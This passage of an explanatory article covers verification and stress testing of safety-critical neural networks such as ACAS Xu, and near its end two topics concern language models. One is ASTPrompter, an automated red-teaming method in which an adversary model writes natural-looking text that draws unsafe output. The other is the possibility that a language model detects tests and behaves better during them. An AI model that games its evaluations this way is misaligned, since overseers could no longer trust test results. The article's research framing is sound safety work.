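An engineer may also need more than a yes-or-no answer, such as how far a network's scores can get from those in its table. The engineer could find out by using a verifier to check whether the gap ever exceeds 10, then 5, then 7, but each check repeats much of the work of the one before. Christopher Strong, Kochenderfer and colleagues extended Marabou to directly find the largest violation in a region, or the smallest change to an input that causes a violation.

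### From one output to a whole flight

Each of the ten properties concerns the network's output at a single moment, and none requires that the aircraft stay apart. A network could give defensible advice every second but alternate between left and right turns, and the drone would fly roughly straight into the intruder. To rule that out, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each advisory moves the drone and so changes the network's next input.

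Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the aircraft could enter. Julian and Kochenderfer applied it to simplified systems modelled on ACAS X in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They divided the possible states into small cells and used a verifier to find every advisory the network could give anywhere in a cell. They then marked every cell the aircraft could reach in one time step under those advisories, allowing for a range of accelerations, and repeated the process. If no marked cell contains a near mid-air collision, the system is safe under the model.

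They proved some networks safe this way. When they allowed the aircraft a wider range of movements, they found potentially unsafe encounters. These are only potentially unsafe because the method marks a whole cell as reachable even if the aircraft can reach only a corner of it. The errors build up from step to step, so the marked region may include collisions that no real flight could produce.

Real motion also involves sines, cosines and products of variables, which tools for linear constraints cannot handle. *OVERT* (2022), by Chelsea Sidrane, Kochenderfer and colleagues, encloses each such function between upper and lower bounds made of straight segments. A verifier can then treat the vehicle and its controller as one problem, and any property it proves for all motion within the bounds also holds for the true motion.

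Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran showed in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) that the original ACAS Xu prototype was unsafe in closed loop. They worked backwards from collisions to the states that could lead to them, first rounding the network's inputs to a grid to keep the calculation finite. Where the proof failed, they refined the grid until they found collisions that also happened without rounding. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favoured the system.

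In one of their encounters, the intruder approaches from behind on nearly the same heading. The networks advise a weak right turn while the distance between the aircraft shrinks from about 4,200 feet to 2,500. They switch to a strong right turn at 2,300 feet, and two seconds later the distance is below 1,800 feet and still falling.

The finding applies to the early research networks and does not show that the ACAS Xu tables are unsafe. But researchers have been proving properties of these same networks since 2017. Many of those proofs are correct, but a drone controlled by the networks can still collide with another aircraft.

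### When the computer rounds

Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, while a computer on an aircraft rounds the result of each calculation. The verifier usually rounds its own calculations too. Reluplex checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error passed one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

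Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding error to attack a verified image classifier in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). A verifier had certified that small changes to certain images would not change the classifier's answer. Jia and Rinard searched near the edge of the certified region and found changes that altered the answer. Engineers can guard against this by proving a slightly stronger property, with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, but they then have to bound that error for the actual flight computer.

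The competition organisers ran into the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so two tools could both score as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network themselves. Ladner and colleagues concede that the result in borderline cases may still depend on the software used to run the network.

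Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, gave 94 answers there that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the work of an AI model. Its developers built it with Claude Code in two months. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in that track, but a regulator would want more than a good competition record. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

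### Controllers that use a camera

Each small ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and engineers can state a sensible range for each. A network that uses camera images takes in thousands of pixels, and nobody can write down the constraints that separate pictures of a runway from every other pattern of pixels. Sydney Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues found a way round this problem in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021).

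Katz and her co-authors studied a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. They trained a second network to generate the image the camera would see, given the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent everything else that varies in the scene. Joining the image generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, which verifiers can handle. They proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and guide it towards the centre.

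The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces glare, a puddle or a parked vehicle, the proof doesn't show what the controller will do when one appears. The team proposed a measure of how well the generated images cover real ones, but it is a statistical estimate from the images they had collected, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate. Verification itself is now easy by comparison. The 2026 competition included 60 problems built on this network, and nine tools produced a result for all of them.

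### What aviation regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in specifying the evidence it expects for machine-learned components. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes EASA's "learning assurance" guidance, under which developers must define the conditions in which the component will operate. They must then show that their training and test data are complete, meaning they cover those conditions in combination, and representative, meaning values occur about as often as they should.

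EASA calls its suggested ways of meeting these objectives "anticipated", and it sets no pass mark. It names the chi-squared test as one way to compare the data with the expected distribution. Stefani and colleagues tried this on simulated encounters from simplified versions of ACAS X and found it unsuitable for such large data sets. With enough data, the test will reject a data set over even a trivial mismatch. They prefer to measure the size of the mismatch, and they suggest thresholds, which they say are not regulatory limits.

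Formal proof also has a place in this process. In a joint 2023 report, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied formal methods as evidence for a network that predicts how much longer an aircraft part will last. For instance, a developer could try to prove that a small sensor error never changes the prediction much. Seven tools in the 2026 competition answered all 62 questions about networks of this kind, so producing the proofs is no longer the obstacle for small networks.

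The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles but does not specify what evidence would be enough to certify a safety-critical network. It favours starting with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes systems that have finished learning before they enter service, as the ACAS Xu networks would have, from those that keep learning in flight.

The European approach could miss combinations of three or more variables that matter for collision avoidance. Stefani and colleagues check whether the data are representative one variable at a time, and check completeness separately on pairs of variables. The collision course that Bak and Tran found depended on the combination of distance, direction, heading, speed and timing, so a data set could pass both checks without containing any encounter like it.

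## Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Engineers can rarely prove much about a complete aircraft or car, because its software, sensors and surroundings are too complicated to write down as equations. Instead they simulate it many times and count the failures. The less often the system fails, the more simulations they need.

If each run fails with probability $p$, the share of failures in $N$ runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. To shrink that to a fraction $e$ of $p$ itself, engineers need about

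$$N \approx \frac{1-p}{p\,e^2}$$

runs. For a failure probability of one in a million and an error of 10 percent, that means about 100 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, needed 1,000 example failures of a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million attempts. Collecting them by plain random simulation took two billion runs, or 520 days of work for one processor core.

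How many runs engineers need also depends on what they want to know. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks. All three use black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs and varies the disturbances, which are chance events in the surroundings such as gusts, sensor errors and other drivers' decisions.

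- Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable such sequence.
- Failure probability estimation works out how often the system will fail.

Falsification alone can find failures that are useless to engineers, such as a crash in which an oncoming car swerves too late for the self-driving car to react. Engineers learn more from a crash caused by slightly late braking and an ordinary sensor error, because it is more likely to happen.

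### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out a way to find the most likely failure. They use a Markov decision process, as the designers of ACAS X did, but with the roles reversed. The agent is now an adversary that picks the disturbances, and the collision-avoidance system is part of its environment. The state $s$ is the state of the simulator, and each action $x$ is a disturbance, such as one pilot starting to turn. The adversary's reward is

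$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{at the end of the run, if the system failed}\\ -d & \text{at the end of the run, if it did not}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a constant of zero or more, $d$ is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of the disturbance. The adversary uses the miss distance to judge whether it is getting closer to a collision. The logarithms make it prefer probable paths, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For two disturbances with probabilities of 1/10 each, the logarithms add up to −4.6, while for a pair with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/1,000 they add up to −7.6. If both pairs cause a collision, the adversary prefers the first.

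Lee and his co-authors used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. It builds a tree of possible flights. At each branch it favours disturbances that have led to high rewards so far, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. It then simulates the rest of the flight with random disturbances and uses the total reward to update its estimates.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search could not save a simulated flight partway through and return to it. The team therefore had the adversary choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same flight, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

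The team tested development versions of ACAS Xa on 100 two-aircraft encounters from an encounter model. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them, while plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, the aircraft had exchanged conflicting messages about who should climb, because the system coordinates them in pairs. ACAS X then gave all three the same climb rate, and they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this rare fault and were working on it.

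Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS II side by side and rewarded the adversary for making only one of them fail. They searched from 2,700 starting encounters and kept the ten best paths from each.

| | Only ACAS X fails | Only TCAS II fails |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions among 27,000 paths | 28 | 39 |
| Starting encounters that led to them | 10 | 22 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, since ten paths from the same start may be almost identical. Neither row shows how often the systems would fail in service, because the adversary was designed to find failures. For failure rates, Lee and colleagues cite ordinary simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In the largest set, of 75 million encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 4.36 in 10,000 with TCAS II and 17 percent lower, at 3.63 in 10,000, with ACAS X. In a much smaller set, it was 54 percent lower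 with ACAS X.

The adversary's failures are more useful for showing why each system goes wrong. In one, an aircraft flies level while another turns and climbs at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X tells the climbing aircraft to level off too late. TCAS II alerts both crews earlier, and the aircraft miss each other. ACAS X issues fewer needless alerts partly because it waits longer before alerting, and that delay causes the failure here. In another encounter, two aircraft approach almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS II issues its advice just as the aircraft cross in altitude, then reverses it, and the pilots' delayed responses take the aircraft through each other's altitude three times. ACAS X alerts slightly earlier and keeps to its first advice.

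These tests assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, which was five seconds for a first advisory. The adversary could make a pilot fly the wrong way during the delay, and ACAS X still seemed to handle most of those cases. But the adversary could not make a crew keep disobeying, as one crew did at Überlingen.

Delecki and colleagues used the same approach on cars. In one of their test problems, a car drives straight across a four-way junction while another turns into its lane. The adversary controls only the errors in the first car's measurements of the other car's position and velocity, a total of 96 numbers over 24 time steps. Random errors cause a failure in about one run in 5,000.

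### From single failures to a probability

The most likely failure may be one of thousands, so it does not give the overall risk. Engineers can estimate that with importance sampling. They simulate from an altered distribution $q$, in which failures are common, and then correct for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the true probability of a path $x$, the estimate is

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

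where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an aircraft fails only when a certain sensor freezes, which happens on one flight in a million. Engineers make the sensor freeze in half of their 1,000 simulated flights. Each of the roughly 500 failures gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, which is one in a million.

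Now suppose the aircraft also fails when a second sensor freezes, which happens equally rarely, and the engineers left that sensor's freeze rate at its natural value. They would almost certainly never see it freeze in 1,000 flights, so they would report half the true risk. Their results would not reveal the error.

Corso and colleagues show that the ideal $q$ would produce only failures, in their true proportions. Every run would then fail and carry the same weight, so the estimate would have no random error. But engineers would already need to know the failure probability to construct this $q$, so in practice they try to learn an approximation.

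In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues estimated how often a neural network misses the runway in camera images taken as an aircraft comes in to land. A flight simulator generated each image from two numbers, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway.

After each round of tests, the team fitted a fast statistical model that predicts failure for every combination of angle and distance and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They used it to choose three more tests: one where the model was most uncertain, one on the predicted border between failure and success, and one inside the predicted failure region. For all three, they favoured conditions likely to occur in real landings. At the end, the team computed the failure probability from the model's predictions at 250,000 points, weighting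 each point by how likely it was.

In 999 simulator runs, Moss and colleagues found 571 failures, where plain simulation would be expected to find about 6. They estimated the failure probability at 0.58 percent, and the estimate settled after just over 400 runs. By the formula above, plain simulation would need about 17,000 runs to get within 10 percent. Nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the method came within 1 percent of them after 999 runs. Moss and colleagues reported that the method was helping to supplement the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. Adding weather, time of day and different airports would make the problem harder, because the number of grid points grows quickly with each new variable.

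Delecki and colleagues worked on problems with far more variables, including 400 for the lunar lander and 1,200 for a system that stops an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. They used a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, in this case sequences of disturbances. The team simulated a batch of sequences, trained the model on those that came closest to failure, and used it to generate sequences that came even closer. They repeated this until the model produced sequences that caused failures.

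In the lander experiment, the diffusion model used 100,000 simulator runs, while plain simulation needed two billion to collect its 1,000 failures. However, the two billion runs also gave an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, and Delecki and colleagues used the diffusion model only to generate failures. Two-thirds of the landings it generated missed the pad, compared with 91 percent for adaptive stress testing. But adaptive stress testing kept finding much the same failure, and its samples came close to only 3 percent of the reference failures, compared with 88 percent for the diffusion model. For an engineer choosing $q$, this coverage matters more than the share of samples that fail, because missing a kind of failure makes the estimated risk too low.

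*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar result for cars. The diffusion model produced failures more often than an older technique, the cross-entropy method, in all but one driving scenario. In that scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too many examples of a rare failure and too few of more common ones.

Kochenderfer's group has also worked on explaining and preventing failures. In *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso (2021) generated failure descriptions in temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events, so that engineers can see what a set of crashes has in common. Alex Kuefler and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings of highway traffic to imitate human drivers, which makes the other cars in a simulation more realistic. In risk-driven perception design, engineers train a vision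 system to prioritize avoiding errors that would lead to an accident. The group's holistic reliability assessment scores a machine-learning model on several properties together, including accuracy, resistance to deliberate attacks and whether its confidence matches how often it is right.

### What simulations leave uncertain

Importance sampling corrects for simulating rare events too often, but not for errors in the simulator. If the sensor in the example really freezes on ten flights in a million, the estimate will be ten times too low, and more runs will only make the engineers more confident in it. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their runway figure depends largely on the approach angles and distances they assumed. They suggest testing some of the simulated conditions in real flights, where it is safe to do so, and comparing the results.

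In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) build such comparisons into the search. They point out that a failure in simulation may come from a flaw in the simulator, and that a scenario that looks safe there may be dangerous in reality. Their method uses a few tests on the target system to learn where the simulator is misleading, then chooses the next tests accordingly. It found up to twice as many failures as the best alternative with the same number of target tests. In some experiments, however, the target was a more detailed simulation, so those results do not show how well the method handles differences between simulation and reality.

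A search that finds no failure is also weak evidence of safety. Adaptive stress testing found no collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a collision was impossible or the search had missed one. Random runs allow a statistical bound on the failure probability. The bound from Corso and colleagues would require about 1.8 trillion failure-free runs to show, with 95 percent confidence, that this probability is below one in a million. That bound is much too cautious for rare failures. The $3/n$ rule used earlier for flight hours would require about three million runs.

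Kochenderfer told Stanford HAI that both the simulator and the mix of scenarios should be as realistic as possible. He also recommends gradual deployment, which helps engineers correct both. This works well for errors that show up often, such as a wrong assumption about how hard people brake, but less well for the rarest failures. If a fleet completes 100,000 trips without a crash, engineers can conclude only that the risk is probably below about 3 in 100,000 per trip in the places where it drove.

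### The textbook, the course and former students

Kochenderfer wrote *Algorithms for Validation* with Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, who had each worked on the methods with him. The printed edition was due on 10 November 2026, and a free PDF has been available since 2025. According to Penguin Random House, the book is for advanced undergraduates and graduate students. It covers how to specify a validation problem, then falsification and failure probabilities, reachability analysis, ways to explain failures, and runtime monitoring (checking a system while it operates). Covering these methods together is useful because simulation can find failures in systems too large to prove safe, while reachability analysis can rule out failures in smaller systems.

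The book accompanies a course on validating safety-critical systems, first taught in 2024, which Kochenderfer described as the first of its kind at Stanford. In JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a doctoral student from his laboratory taught programmers some of the same methods, using the example of two aircraft on a collision course with measurement errors that mislead the controller. Former students have also taken the methods into industry, including at the company Valgo.

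### Testing language models

By 2025 Kochenderfer was calling the validation of language models a major focus of his research. He thinks their common-sense knowledge could make household robots and pilots' assistants much more useful, provided the models do not invent facts or give harmful information.

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied adaptive stress testing to language models. The state is the conversation so far, and the adversary is a second language model that adds the next piece of text. It earns a reward when the tested model responds with unsafe content, and a further reward for text that the tested model would have been likely to write. The second reward is useful because many earlier automated attacks produced strange text that a filter could catch and that ordinary users would never type. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the adversary succeeded 5.1 times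 as often as earlier methods, with text that was 2.1 times as likely.

The models in these experiments had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the success rates do not apply to commercial chatbots. A separate AI safety filter judged which responses were unsafe, so its mistakes affect the results. The measure of likelihood is based on what the tested model would write, which may differ a good deal from what its users write, so it is less realistic than an encounter model fitted to radar data. Engineers can find failures this way, but they cannot estimate how often failures will happen without a realistic model of the users, including those trying to get round the safeguards.

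All of these methods also assume that a system responds to the same input in the same way in a test and in use. The ACAS X table does, because it is a fixed list of numbers. But in 2015 US regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. A language model might likewise detect a test and behave better than it would with a real user. Importance sampling cannot correct for that, because its weights adjust only for how often an input occurs. More natural test prompts might give the model fewer clues, but developers would still have to compare its behaviour in tests and in real use, which they can only do after some people have started using it.
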